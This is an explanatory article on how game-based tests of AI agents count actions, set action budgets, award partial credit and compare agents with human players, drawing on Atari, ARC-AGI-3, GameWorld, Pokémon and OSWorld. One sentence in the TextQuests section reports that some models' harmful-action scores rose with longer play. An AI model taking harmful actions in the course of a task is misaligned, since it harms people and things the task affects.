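# Action budgets, checkpoints and human baselines in game-based tests of AI agents

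## How a game becomes a test of an AI agent

In game-based testing, an AI agent plays a game or operates some other interactive program, and the tester turns the record of play into a score. Games suit this purpose because they have a goal, respond to every move and can be restarted from the same position any number of times. Atari console games were the standard testbed of the 2010s. Since 2024, researchers have also tested agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on dungeon games, browser games and specially written puzzles. The score always depends on rules the tester adds, such as how many moves the agent gets and how much credit it earns for partial progress.

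### The loop, and a small example

Play runs in a loop. The *environment*, the game or program, produces an observation, such as a screenshot or a paragraph of text. The *agent* then chooses an *action*, one input that the test counts, such as a key press, a click or a typed command. The environment carries it out and produces the next observation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes this loop as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

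A language model by itself only takes in text or images and puts out text. The software around it, called the *harness*, supplies prompts, memory and tools and passes the model's chosen actions to the game. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six games for language models, treats the agent as a model plus a prompting strategy, and its code lets a researcher change either one alone. Here, too, "agent" means the model and harness together.

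Corridor, an invented game, illustrates the remaining terms. It is played on a row of fifteen squares, numbered 0 to 14. The player starts on square 5, a key is on square 0, a locked door is on square 9, and the exit is square 14. The inputs are left, right, up, wait and restart. Walking into the door with the key opens it and uses up the key. Square 7 has a cupboard, which opens if the player presses up while holding the key. The cupboard is empty, and opening it uses up the key, leaving the player in a *dead end*, a state in which only a restart can help. Beyond the door, a blade falls on square 11 on every even-numbered action, counted from the start of the level, and a hit resets the whole level.

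The shortest solution takes 20 actions: five steps left, fourteen steps right and one wait. Without the wait, the player steps onto square 11 on action 16, just as the blade comes down.

An *episode* is one stretch of play, from a reset to the exit or the next reset. Corridor has a single *level*, a stage with its own start and winning condition; a longer game would string several together. Suppose the tester sets an *action budget*, the largest number of actions the agent may take, of 60 per run. A run may then hold several episodes, because neither the blade nor the restart key refills the budget. The tester also names four *checkpoints* that earn partial credit: holding the key, opening the door, passing the blade and reaching the exit. The *progress score* runs from 0 to 1 and is here the share of checkpoints passed in the run's best episode. The *success rate* is the share of runs that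 reach the exit. Three runs by one agent might go like this:

| Run | What happens | Exit reached | Progress | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the key, hesitates a little, crosses behind the blade | Yes | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | Opens the cupboard on action 13, wanders, restarts on action 35, then plays perfectly | Yes | 1 | 55 |
| 3 | Means to cross behind the blade but steps too early on actions 16, 32 and 48 | No | 0.5 | 60 |

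The success rate is two in three and the mean progress is 0.83. If the tester had set the budget at 40, run 2 would have stopped just as the agent picked up the key for the second time. The agent would have played the same way, but the success rate would have fallen to one in three and the mean progress to 0.58.

### What "it finished the game" leaves out

Agents now finish some long and well-known games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the playthrough of the 3D puzzle game cost $571. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, September 2026) reports what appears to be the first NetHack win by a language-model agent. NetHack is an unforgiving dungeon game that, according to Paglieri and colleagues, takes people years to master without outside guides. Kenny has never won it. GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns,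 using a harness it had written itself and with access to the game's source code. A person playing from memory on a first attempt faces a different task, as does an agent without those aids.

The number of tries matters most when early tries don't count toward the score. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game, 10 or 30 times in a row, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs count. The agents know this and can use the earlier ones to experiment. The models tested by July 2026 hardly improved with practice, but the way their scores are summarized still matters. Epoch AI mainly reports the better of the final two playthroughs in a run of ten, which can never be lower than their average.

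An agent's score can depend heavily on its harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a harness from researchers at Duke University. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0.0% both with and without it, which suggests that the harness contained strategies fitted to particular games. The foundation therefore runs its official leaderboard without a harness and keeps a separate community leaderboard for results that rely on one.

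Some help is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the game. The 2025 post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared two publicised attempts at Pokémon and found that Google's Gemini had detailed text labels and a written minimap, while Claude arguably had the better tool for walking to a chosen spot. Without a refined harness, models from three companies struggled to leave the first room. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported a more recent win in which the model picked from lists of choices and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. An agent may not even see what a player sees. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026), the agent cleared a starting zone by reading the server's network traffic and data files, so it didn't have to interpret a screen.

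Finally, interpreting an agent's score requires knowing how hard people find the game. Epoch AI guesses that newcomers to Earthborne Rangers would complete between 0 and 8 of 21 objectives, while an experienced player reached 20. By those figures, an agent that completes 8 could accurately be described as matching a very good beginner or as doing less than half of what the expert did. For Corridor, suppose that ten people play it for the first time and the typical one gets out in 25 actions. Run 1 is then about as good as a newcomer's play, and run 2 took more than twice as many actions.

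### Three questions a game can answer

The success rate measures whether the agent finishes, and the progress score measures how far it gets. *Action efficiency* measures how few actions it needs to reach the goal. Runs 1 and 2 of Corridor tie on success and progress but differ widely in action efficiency.

The most useful measure depends on how hard the game is for the agents being tested. If no agent finishes, every success rate is zero and only progress distinguishes the agents. Paglieri and colleagues score their shorter tasks as 0 or 100 and give partial credit in the text adventures, in the survival game Crafter and in NetHack, where a win can take hundreds of thousands of steps. If most agents finish, their progress scores cluster near 1, and the amount of interaction they needed is more informative. Now that agents have finished Portal and NetHack, more of the interest is likely to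 shift to that amount.

Interaction can mean the play an agent needs in order to learn a game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reported an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games within 390 million frames of play. An earlier system, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames to do the same. Interaction can also mean the number of actions in the playthrough that is scored. *ARC-AGI-3* combines the two meanings by counting every action an agent takes the first time it plays a game, which includes both finding out the rules and using them. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares that count with a human one.

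### A short history of limits and human comparisons

Limits on play began as a practical way to stop the few games that might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent can avoid losing points indefinitely by never serving. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) therefore capped each episode at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the software that turned Atari games into a standard testbed. Their agents acted every five frames, so they could make at most 3,600 decisions per episode.

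Later researchers often allowed 30 minutes instead. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the longer limit makes scores about six times higher in easy games such as Atlantis, where the agent never dies and keeps scoring until time runs out. Several leading agents had nearly identical scores on such games because all of them had run out of time. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed stopping an episode after five minutes without any reward and otherwise letting it run, up to a technical limit of 100 hours. Their proposal has not replaced the 30-minute limit, which *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses.

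The human side of the comparison was just as loose. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and said plainly that this was only for orientation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used an expert's median score after about two hours with each game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe the scale that became usual:

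100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The usual scale sets random play at 0% and the human score at 100%, so an agent's result can depend heavily on which human is chosen. In the submarine game Seaquest, the best learning agent in 2012 scored 665, random play 108 and the beginner 156, which puts the agent at about 1,160%. Measured against the 2013 expert's score of 28,010, the same agent is at 2%. Toromanoff and colleagues showed the same effect across the whole collection of games by replacing the human scores with world records. The median for Rainbow, then a leading agent, fell from about 200% to 4.2%.

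People and agents also had very unequal amounts of practice. The 2015 agent, DQN, trained on 200 million frames, which *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) puts at around 925 hours of play. A later benchmark, Atari 100k, cut the allowance to 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the human testers had roughly the same amount.

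Robot navigation researchers instead scored the length of the path. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), by a working group of Anderson, Chang and colleagues, recommended a measure called SPL, which gives a successful trip less credit the longer the robot's path is compared with the shortest route. The paper also recommended that the agent signal its arrival with a special "done" action, so that passing the goal by chance would earn nothing, and that researchers report how much of the building the agent had seen before the test. SPL is still a key measure in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), and *ARC-AGI-3* names it as the inspiration for its own score.

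Language-model agents did poorly in these tests at first. In *BALROG*, at the end of 2024, the best model averaged 32.6% progress on the text versions of the six games, and the best result on NetHack was 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack less than two years later. Part of that gap is due to the harness. The 2024 models saw only their last 16 observations and had no source code to read, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate how much the models themselves improved.

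### Planning and control

*Planning* means choosing a sequence of moves that leads to the goal, taking into account what each move will make possible or impossible later. *Control* means carrying out an intended move in the right place and at the right time. In Corridor, saving the key for the door is planning, and stepping onto square 11 on the intended beat is control. Run 2 lost time because of poor planning, and run 3 failed because of poor control.

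An early Atari experiment comes close to isolating planning. Bellemare and colleagues let two search programs test moves in a copy of the game before making them, so neither needed to predict what an input would do. The first tried all sequences evenly and could look only about a third of a second ahead. The second concentrated on promising sequences and looked further ahead. In Seaquest, where the player must collect a swimmer and surface before the air runs out, the first scored 288 and the second scored 5,132.

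The line between control failures and planning failures is harder to draw with language models. Paglieri and colleagues saw GPT-4o die repeatedly in NetHack from eating rotten food, although the same model described this as very dangerous when asked. The key press worked as intended, but the model did not use this information in choosing the move. On the definition above, that makes it a planning failure rather than a control failure, though an unusual one.

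Designers hope to see both abilities in games because a game makes each depend on the other. An agent scores nothing for a good plan until it makes the right inputs, and without a plan it can reach a locked door with no key, however skilful its inputs. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the 34 browser games in their *GameWorld* benchmark partly for this mix of strategy and precise timing. Other designers try to test abilities separately. *ARC-AGI-3* limits its controls to a handful of keys and a click, and its games wait for each move, so that the difficulty lies in working out the rules. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) switch harness modules for perception, memory and reasoning on and off to see which one a model was missing. Even Corridor shows why such measures are needed. With a budget of 40, runs 2 and 3 both count as failures, and the success rate does not show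 that one agent wasted its key and the other mistimed a step.

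## What counts as one action

A budget of 100 actions means nothing until the tester has said what one action is. Suppose an agent has to walk through a maze along a path of 120 squares, passing four doors on its way to the exit. The tester could count each press of an arrow key, each batch of up to ten presses that the agent sends together, or each command of the form "go to the next door". A flawless walk then comes to three very different totals:

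| Unit | Actions for the whole walk | Result with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One key press | 120 | The agent stops 20 squares short of the exit |
| A batch of up to ten presses | 12 | The agent gets out with 88 actions left |
| "Go to the next door" or "go to the exit" | 5 | The agent gets out with 95 actions left |

The route is the same each time and contains no wrong step, yet the agent that pays for every key press fails.

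Dividing the number of presses by ten gives only the minimum number of batches. For a 120-press maze that is 12, which an agent reaches only if it can see ten steps ahead every time. If the maze has thirty short straight stretches and the agent sends one batch for each, the total is 30. Batching also changes how much a mistake adds to the count. With single presses, one step down a wrong passage and one step back add two presses to 120, or less than 2%. In a batch of ten, a wrong fourth press also throws off the remaining six, because the agent sees nothing until the batch is over. If recovering takes one extra batch, the total rises from 12 to 13, or about 8%. With door commands, the software finds the way between doors, so the count no longer measures how well the agent does that.

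### Turns, clicks and typed commands

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* currently defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the game state. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Animation frames don't add to the count either, so if one key press sends an object sliding across the screen, the agent receives a series of frames but has used only one action.

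ARC Prize's *Actions* lists seven numbered inputs, and each game offers some of them. Four usually stand for directions, the fifth is for things like rotating or picking up, the sixth is a click on a chosen cell, and the seventh is undo. A click counts as one action, just as a key press does, although it selects one of the 4,096 cells in a 64-by-64 grid. That is 12 bits of choice, compared with 2 bits for one of four directions, so the same number of actions can involve very different amounts of decision-making.

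In text games the natural unit is the typed command, so "open the mailbox" counts as one action. Testers still need a rule for combined actions. In Zork and other classic text adventures, a player can pick up everything in a room with "take all", or type several commands on one line, separated by full stops. Counting such a line as one action gives a lower total than counting each command.

### GameWorld's two interfaces

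Ouyang and colleagues give agents at most 100 actions per task in GameWorld, and one action is one command in one model response. They test two kinds of agent. A *computer-use agent* issues raw mouse and keyboard commands. A *generalist agent* picks from a list of named moves written for each game. In the benchmark's Mario game, a jump to the right goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot with the rules, the task and the permitted controls.
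2. The model replies with one command. The computer-use agent asks for the up and right arrow keys together, and the generalist agent asks for `jump_right`.
3. For the generalist agent, a parser looks up the name in a fixed table and replaces it with the matching keys. The same name always gives the same keys.
4. The software checks that the game permits those keys, presses them, holds them for a set time and lets go.
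5. An evaluator reads the new game state and updates the score, and the next round begins.

Both agents have now sent the game the same input and used one action, but the work behind that action can differ. In Minesweeper, the generalist agent names a cell by its row and column and the parser supplies the position on the screen, whereas the computer-use agent has to find the right pixels itself. A click command also moves the mouse to the target, so an agent that moves the pointer first and then clicks uses two actions for the same result.

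Ouyang and colleagues ban macros, which are single commands that bundle several decisions. For example, they reject `craft_a_workbench()`, which would take several steps in the Minecraft-like game. With macros, an agent could make ten moves that count as one action, as in the batch row of the maze table, and the limit of 100 would no longer allow every agent the same amount of play. The ban also makes the agent look at the screen again after every command.

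Key combinations are different because they express a single decision. In a platform game, pressing right and then up makes the character step and then jump straight up. Jumping across a gap requires pressing both keys at once, so a limit of one key at a time would make some moves impossible.

The number of actions a task takes also depends on how long each press lasts. GameWorld usually holds each input for 200 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the game, so 100 actions amount to roughly 20 to 50 seconds of play. If a 200-millisecond press moves the character one square through the maze and a 400-millisecond press moves it two, a walk that takes 120 of the shorter presses takes 60 of the longer ones. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a benchmark of Game Boy and MS-DOS games, held keys for half a second by default but let agents choose a different duration, so the length of an action could vary. The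 paper reports that this option was confusing because it is hard to convey the passage of time to the agent.

GameWorld gives agents and people the same budget of 100 actions, but it counts people's actions slightly differently. Its human players, two graduate students, were limited to 100 mouse clicks or key presses. In Wordle, a computer-use agent can type a five-letter guess as one command, while a person has to press five keys, so six guesses take the agent 6 actions and the person 30. In other games the difference may favour the person. Someone who can hold down an arrow key may cross a whole corridor with one press, and the paper mentions no limit on how long the students could hold a key.

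### Pokémon in four units

The definition of an action can differ widely even between papers on nearly the same game, as with the early Pokémon games. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an action is a button held for 8 frames and released for 16, so the agent makes one decision every 24 frames, or about every 0.4 seconds. The environment in *PokeRL* (2026) sends two button presses for each movement action, because the first only turns the character and the second moves it.

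*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes Pokémon runs in which one action can be a whole batch of button presses. The report gives the length of two runs in hours, 813 and 406.5, to allow for the time each action takes. Action counts from different Pokémon set-ups cannot be compared without time or cost figures. An agent that thinks for several minutes and then sends a long batch can have a low action count and a large bill. Hours are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on how fast the model's servers respond.

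*SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the game's own frames, so it doesn't have to define one action. In its test on Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 won the first badge after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. At the Game Boy's rate of roughly 60 frames per second, that is about 11 minutes of play for the record and 45 minutes for Opus 5. Ten button presses with the same in-game timing take the same number of frames whether the agent sends them one by one or in a batch. However, a frame count doesn't show how many decisions the agent made.

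### Invalid moves, waiting and undo

A model may reply with ordinary prose instead of a command, or ask for a key that the game doesn't allow. GameWorld logs such a reply as invalid and carries out nothing. Ouyang and colleagues' description of its loop suggests that the reply still uses up a step, although they don't state this outright. The rule hardly mattered for most of the models they tested, all now superseded, because fewer than 0.1% of commands were invalid in 15 of 18 pairings of model and interface. For GLM-4.6V the figure was 8.3%, so it would lose about eight of every 100 actions if invalid replies do use up steps.

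In ARC-AGI-3, what happens after a malformed reply depends on the harness. ARC Prize warns that its reference agent for language models raises an error and ends the game if the reply is anything but a valid action name. It suggests using the first valid name in the reply, or falling back on a random move or a repeat of the last one. A reply that includes "ACTION1" in a full sentence could therefore end the game in one harness but be accepted as a move in another.

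Walking into a wall is a legal input that has no effect. GameWorld counts it as one command, like any other. ARC-AGI-3's definition is less clear because, read literally, it covers only inputs that affect the game state. This matters in games without instructions, where an agent may have to bump into things to find out which are solid.

Waiting counts as an action in GameWorld, and it is often the right one. In Flappy Bird, the agent waits to let the bird sink and flaps to make it rise. GameWorld's two interfaces sometimes treat waiting differently. In World's Hardest Game, where the player has to slip past patrolling enemies, the generalist agent's list of moves includes a wait, but the prompt for computer-use agents gives the four arrow keys as the only legal actions. A computer-use agent that follows the prompt would have to pass the time by moving about or pushing against a wall. ARC-AGI-3's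 games stand still between turns, so an agent can pause to think without the game changing.

Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo action. Undo changes the game state, so it counts as an action under the definition, and a wrong move followed by an undo uses two actions. Undoing can still save actions overall. With an undo key, the agent in run 2 of Corridor could have taken back its mistake at the cupboard immediately and reached the exit on action 22 instead of action 55.

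### Resets and game over

Agents restart in ARC-AGI-3 with an input called RESET. According to ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance*, it restarts the current level if the agent has acted since that level began, and otherwise restarts the whole game. Two resets in a row therefore erase the agent's progress on every level it has completed. In competition mode, which is required for the Kaggle contest and for the benchmark's leaderboard of unverified results, every reset restarts only the current level.

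The scoring rules don't mention RESET, but they list "retries" among the things that don't count, which a reader could take to include restarting a level. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, has the fuller wording "retries within the model itself", so the exemption covers repeated attempts at producing an answer, before anything is sent to the game. Rodionov (2026) states that a reset counts as an action in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models ...?*, a test of coding agents on the 25 public games.

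The people who supplied the human baseline could also reset a level whenever they liked. Some did so after finding the solution, to replay the level more efficiently. The comparison is fair only if actions from abandoned attempts count toward a person's total, as they do for an agent. Otherwise a person could explore for 50 actions, reset, solve the level in 15, and have only the 15 recorded.

The sources differ on what happens to inputs after a game over. ARC Prize accepts only RESET at that point and returns an error for anything else. Rodionov reports that actions sent between the game over and the reset remain in the recorded budget. Both may be true, since Rodionov ran the games through a custom harness that could have logged inputs the game rejected. Either way, an agent should check whether the game has ended before sending another input.

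GameWorld is more lenient. When the agent loses its last life, the software automatically restarts the game without using an action, and the agent plays on with whatever remains of its 100 actions. Choosing to start over does use actions. In the platform game Captain Callisto, the restart command uses one, and the agent then needs another to get the level going again.

Like GameWorld's automatic restart, a hit from Corridor's blade starts a new attempt without using an action. After the third hit in run 3, the agent had 12 of its 60 actions left for a last attempt. If each restart had required a counted key press, it would have had only 9.

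## Setting the action budget and what happens when it runs out

After defining what counts as an action, a tester must decide how many the agent gets. Testers have used the same number for every task, scaled the number to human play, set a high ceiling, or set a time limit instead. Each choice stops different runs. Testers also need a rule for an agent that dies early with most of its actions unused.

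### Ways to choose a limit

The simplest choice is to give every task the same budget, as GameWorld does with 100 actions. But tasks differ in length, so a limit that is ample for one may be too low for another. Ouyang and colleagues tested two human players. The better prepared one had studied the rules and practised the controls, but still reached the target on only 131 of 170 tasks (77.1%). This result doesn't show whether 100 actions are enough for the other 39.

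ARC Prize ties the limit to human play instead. In official ARC-AGI-3 runs, an agent may take at most five times as many actions on a level as the human median. In one game, vc33, people need fewer than five actions for level 1 and about 50 for level 6, so the agent gets fewer than 25 on level 1 and about 250 on level 6. *ARC-AGI-3* says the limit is there to save money, since testing leading models on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars. A level that took more actions than the limit allows would earn almost no credit anyway.

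Setting the budget as a multiple of human play also has drawbacks. The tester has to collect human data for every level before testing any agent. The limit is tightest on the levels people work out fastest, so an agent that needs 30 actions to work out level 1 of vc33 never reaches level 2. Unused actions from an easy level also don't carry over to a hard one.

Rodionov set a flat ceiling of 1,500 actions per level for coding agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The highest human baseline on any of those levels is 578 actions, so the agent could use about 2.6 times that many. On a level with a baseline of 61, it could use almost 25 times as many. One agent spent 1,008 actions on such a level before solving it, whereas ARC Prize's rule would have stopped it after about 305. Rodionov excluded this run from the results because a computer restart had interrupted its batch. On the longest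 levels, the flat ceiling is stricter than ARC Prize's rule. Nine levels have baselines of at least 300, and Rodionov warns that 1,500 actions may be too few for some games.

A test can also limit time instead of actions. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the agent 60 minutes and no limit on actions. Their benchmark has six puzzle games and 16 tasks, most of which consist of three to ten levels in a row. The hour covers everything the agent does, including finding the game in the menu, thinking, waiting and restarting. They wanted the agent to manage the whole session, including deciding whether to abandon a lost board, so failed attempts also count against the hour.

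One person solved all 16 tasks under the same time limit, using from 45 to 2,500 clicks, drags and swipes per task. A limit of 100 actions would have stopped that person from solving 13 of them. But a time limit gives faster models an advantage. The agents typically took about six and a half seconds per call to the game, which allows about 550 calls in an hour. A model that takes twice as long per call gets half as many, however good its moves are.

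Some limits are only a safeguard, and agents rarely reach them. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build and repair games in the editor Roblox Studio, and stops them after 300 seconds or 200 tool calls. In 98.6% of attempts at the main tasks, the agent stopped by itself. The other 1.4% ran out of time, and none reached 200 calls. The limits therefore explain very few of the failures, since even the best model failed almost half of its attempts.

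A tester can also end a run when the agent stalls. Rodionov did so if the agent handed back control twice in a row without making a move. Similarly, Toromanoff and colleagues proposed stopping an Atari episode after five minutes without reward. Rodionov's rule doesn't stop an agent that walks in circles, because it is still making moves.

### Why long runs are expensive

A long run takes more computation than its number of steps suggests, because the harness often sends the model the whole history of play each time it chooses a move. If every step adds the same amount of material, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the amount the model reads. It reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of material in a 100-step run and 20,100 steps' worth in a 200-step run.

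Harnesses can reduce this cost by replacing old turns with a summary, and providers charge less for input that repeats what they have just processed. In Zhang and colleagues' 384 episodes, the models processed 5.65 billion input tokens, the small units that represent text and images, and generated 30.7 million. Repeated input made up 97.7% of the input tokens, and the estimated bill was $868.

Rodionov's runs also took a long time, with a median of 4 hours and 26 minutes and a maximum of 53 hours. To finish in under three weeks, Rodionov paid for nine subscriptions, $1,800 in total, and ran up to 18 games at once.

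### The budget as a cut-off

If a run uses up b actions without reaching the goal, we know only that b actions were not enough. The agent may have been one move from the goal or permanently stuck. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* because the number of actions needed, if the agent could finish at all, is known only to be greater than b.

An agent may also quit before its time runs out. In 160 *LongPuzzleBench* episodes where general-purpose models could use only the mouse and keyboard, agents succeeded in 84, ran out of time in 41, and quit in 35. Fifteen of the 41 that ran out of time had solved a level in the last 15 minutes, so some would probably have made further progress with more time. GPT-5.6-Sol had solved nine of ten levels on the hardest Maze Paint task when its hour ended. A longer time limit would not have changed the 35 episodes where the agent quit unless it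 also changed the decision to quit.

To see how much a result depends on the limit, the tester can plot success against budget:

S(b) = (number of runs that reach the goal within b actions) / (number of runs)

The curve starts at zero and can only rise or stay level as b grows. Where it goes flat, extra actions have stopped helping.

Suppose two agents each play Corridor ten times with a budget of 200 actions. Agent A heads straight for the exit. It gets out in six runs, after 22, 24, 24, 26, 30 and 38 actions. In the other four, it wastes the key on the cupboard and never restarts. Agent B first tries out the controls and the squares, and often has to start again. It gets out in nine runs, after 45, 48, 70, 85, 95, 110, 130, 150 and 180 actions, and fails in the other one.

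| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 0% |
| 50 | 60% | 20% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 150 | 60% | 80% |
| 200 | 60% | 90% |

With 50 actions, A looks three times as good as B, but with 200, B is clearly ahead. The agents are tied at 110 actions, and B leads from 130 on. A tester who looked only at the 50-action results would record four failures for A and eight for B, without knowing that A's four were permanent and that seven of B's eight needed only more actions.

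The tester can fill in every row from one set of long runs, because a run that reaches the exit on action 70 is a failure at every budget below 70 and a success at every budget from 70 up. This assumes the agent would play the same way under a smaller limit. An agent that knows it has only 50 actions might skip exploring, and then the tester needs separate runs for each budget.

Cut-offs also distort averages by making them depend on the tester's arbitrary choice of budget. *HybridCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer by mouse and typed commands, allows 50 steps per task and records a task as 50 steps if the agent runs out. By the same convention, agent A would average 36 actions in Corridor with a budget of 50 and 96 with a budget of 200, although it played identically. Its median is 34 in both cases, because the budget doesn't affect the median as long as more than half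 the runs finish within it.

### When the character dies

The simplest rule is to end the run when the agent dies. VLATIM, a benchmark of physics puzzles that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, follows this rule and gives the agent one attempt. GameWorld instead restarts the game automatically and keeps the best progress from any attempt. Ouyang and colleagues chose this approach so that one early mistake would not reduce an otherwise competent run to zero.

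The two rules favor different playing styles. For example, a level might have a dangerous jump just before the exit. A reckless agent runs straight at it, using 20 actions per attempt and surviving 30% of the time. A cautious agent studies the jump first, using 80 actions per attempt and surviving 80% of the time. If k full attempts fit into the budget and the agent learns nothing from dying, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of surviving one attempt.

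| Rule | Reckless agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Death ends the run, 100 actions | 30% | 80% |
| Reset and continue, 60 actions | 66% | 0% |
| Reset and continue, 100 actions | 83% | 80% |
| Reset and continue, 160 actions | 94% | 96% |

If death ends the run, the score is the chance of surviving a single attempt, and the cautious agent scores much higher than the reckless one. If the game resets after a death, the score is the chance of surviving at least one attempt. The reckless agent then gets five attempts in 100 actions while the cautious agent gets one, and their scores are almost equal. Counting only the best attempt's progress has a similar effect on partial scores, because an agent that makes many short attempts has more chances to get lucky.

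Resetting also gives agents credit for learning. In Corridor, an agent that dies under the blade and waits briefly on its next attempt has shown learning that a single attempt couldn't reveal. The tester can't use the reset rule alone to distinguish that agent from one that got lucky on the fifth try, so the tester also needs to record the number of deaths.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out automatic resets. In two of their games, a legal move can lead to a dead end without any message, and the agent has to notice this and restart by itself. An automatic reset would do this for the agent. To test how hard it is, they gave GPT-5.6-Sol 24 boards that were already lost. It got back to a solvable board in 8 cases, and in 23 when they told it that the board needed recovery.

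The harness may give the agent extra help when it dies. Rodionov's software prompts the agent to explain why it died before it tries again. A later version adds another prompt if the agent has used more than 50 actions on the level since the last one, to make it consider what it has overlooked and what it will do differently. With this version, GPT-5.5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 74.8 to 82.0. Rodionov had also sped up the program through which the agent plays, so the gain can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

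### What extra steps have bought

Three tests let the same agent play or work under different limits. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures that normally stops at 500 steps, includes a comparison with 800 steps. *OS-Symphony* (2026) lists results at 50 and 100 steps on OSWorld, a benchmark of short everyday tasks on a desktop computer. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators wrote much longer tasks, which take a skilled person about 1.6 hours at the median, and ran agents with 150, 300 and 500 steps. The models in this table are no longer the newest:

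| Test | Agent | Result at the lower limit | Result at higher limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextQuests, no clues | GPT-5 | 37.8% progress at 500 steps | 41.2% at 800 |
| TextQuests, no clues | GPT-5-mini | 15.9% progress at 500 steps | 21.1% at 800 |
| TextQuests, with clues | GPT-5 | 70.0% progress at 500 steps | 74.7% at 800 |
| OSWorld | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 54.1% success at 50 steps | 56.6% at 100 |
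| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 13–14% success at 150 steps | 13–14% at 300 and 500 |

*TextQuests* describes the progress after 500 steps as minimal, which is fair for GPT-5. Without clues, it gained about 7.6 points per 100 steps in the first 500 steps and 1.1 points per 100 steps afterwards. Clues raised its progress at 500 steps by about 32 points, far more than extra steps did, so GPT-5 mostly lacked information. The description fits GPT-5-mini less well, because 300 more steps raised its progress by a third. Longer play also inflates any cumulative score. GPT-5's score for harmful actions in the games rose from 17.2 to 26.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 15.9 to 39.8.

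On the original OSWorld, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps added only 2.5 points. The behavior of the agent built for *OS-Symphony* may help explain why. Most of its successes and most of its failures occur within the first 15 steps, and it tends to end tasks early with high confidence. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 or 100 can affect only a minority of tasks for such an agent. The 54% and 57% results are old, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

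On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did no better with a limit of 500 steps than with 150. It used 95 steps on average, so many runs probably ended before reaching even the lowest limit. Claude Opus 4.8, working one action at a time, used about 190 of its 500 steps and completed 18.5% of the tasks. In a comparison by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The models had steps left, and they used less than 7% of their steps to recover from errors and repair them. XLANG Lab and its collaborators conclude that more turns do not lead to task completion.

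Their step limit allows some agents more actions than others, though, because an agent can send several actions in one step. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), an October paper that still uses these June results as its reference, notes that GPT-5.5 sent its actions in batches while most of the other agents sent them singly. Claude Opus 4.7 was tested both ways. With batching, it made 597 tool calls in 161 steps and completed 18.2% of the tasks. Sending one call at a time, it made 318 calls in 318 steps and completed 13.9%. An agent that batches also looks at the screen less often, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger action budget.

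*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) breaks agents' work on similar tasks into subgoals and counts the steps spent on each. On average, agents spend 6.2 steps on a subgoal they complete, 18.7 on one where they make some progress but never finish, and 18.8 on one that turns out to be impossible. If other agents behave the same way, a larger budget mainly gives them more steps to spend where they are already stuck.

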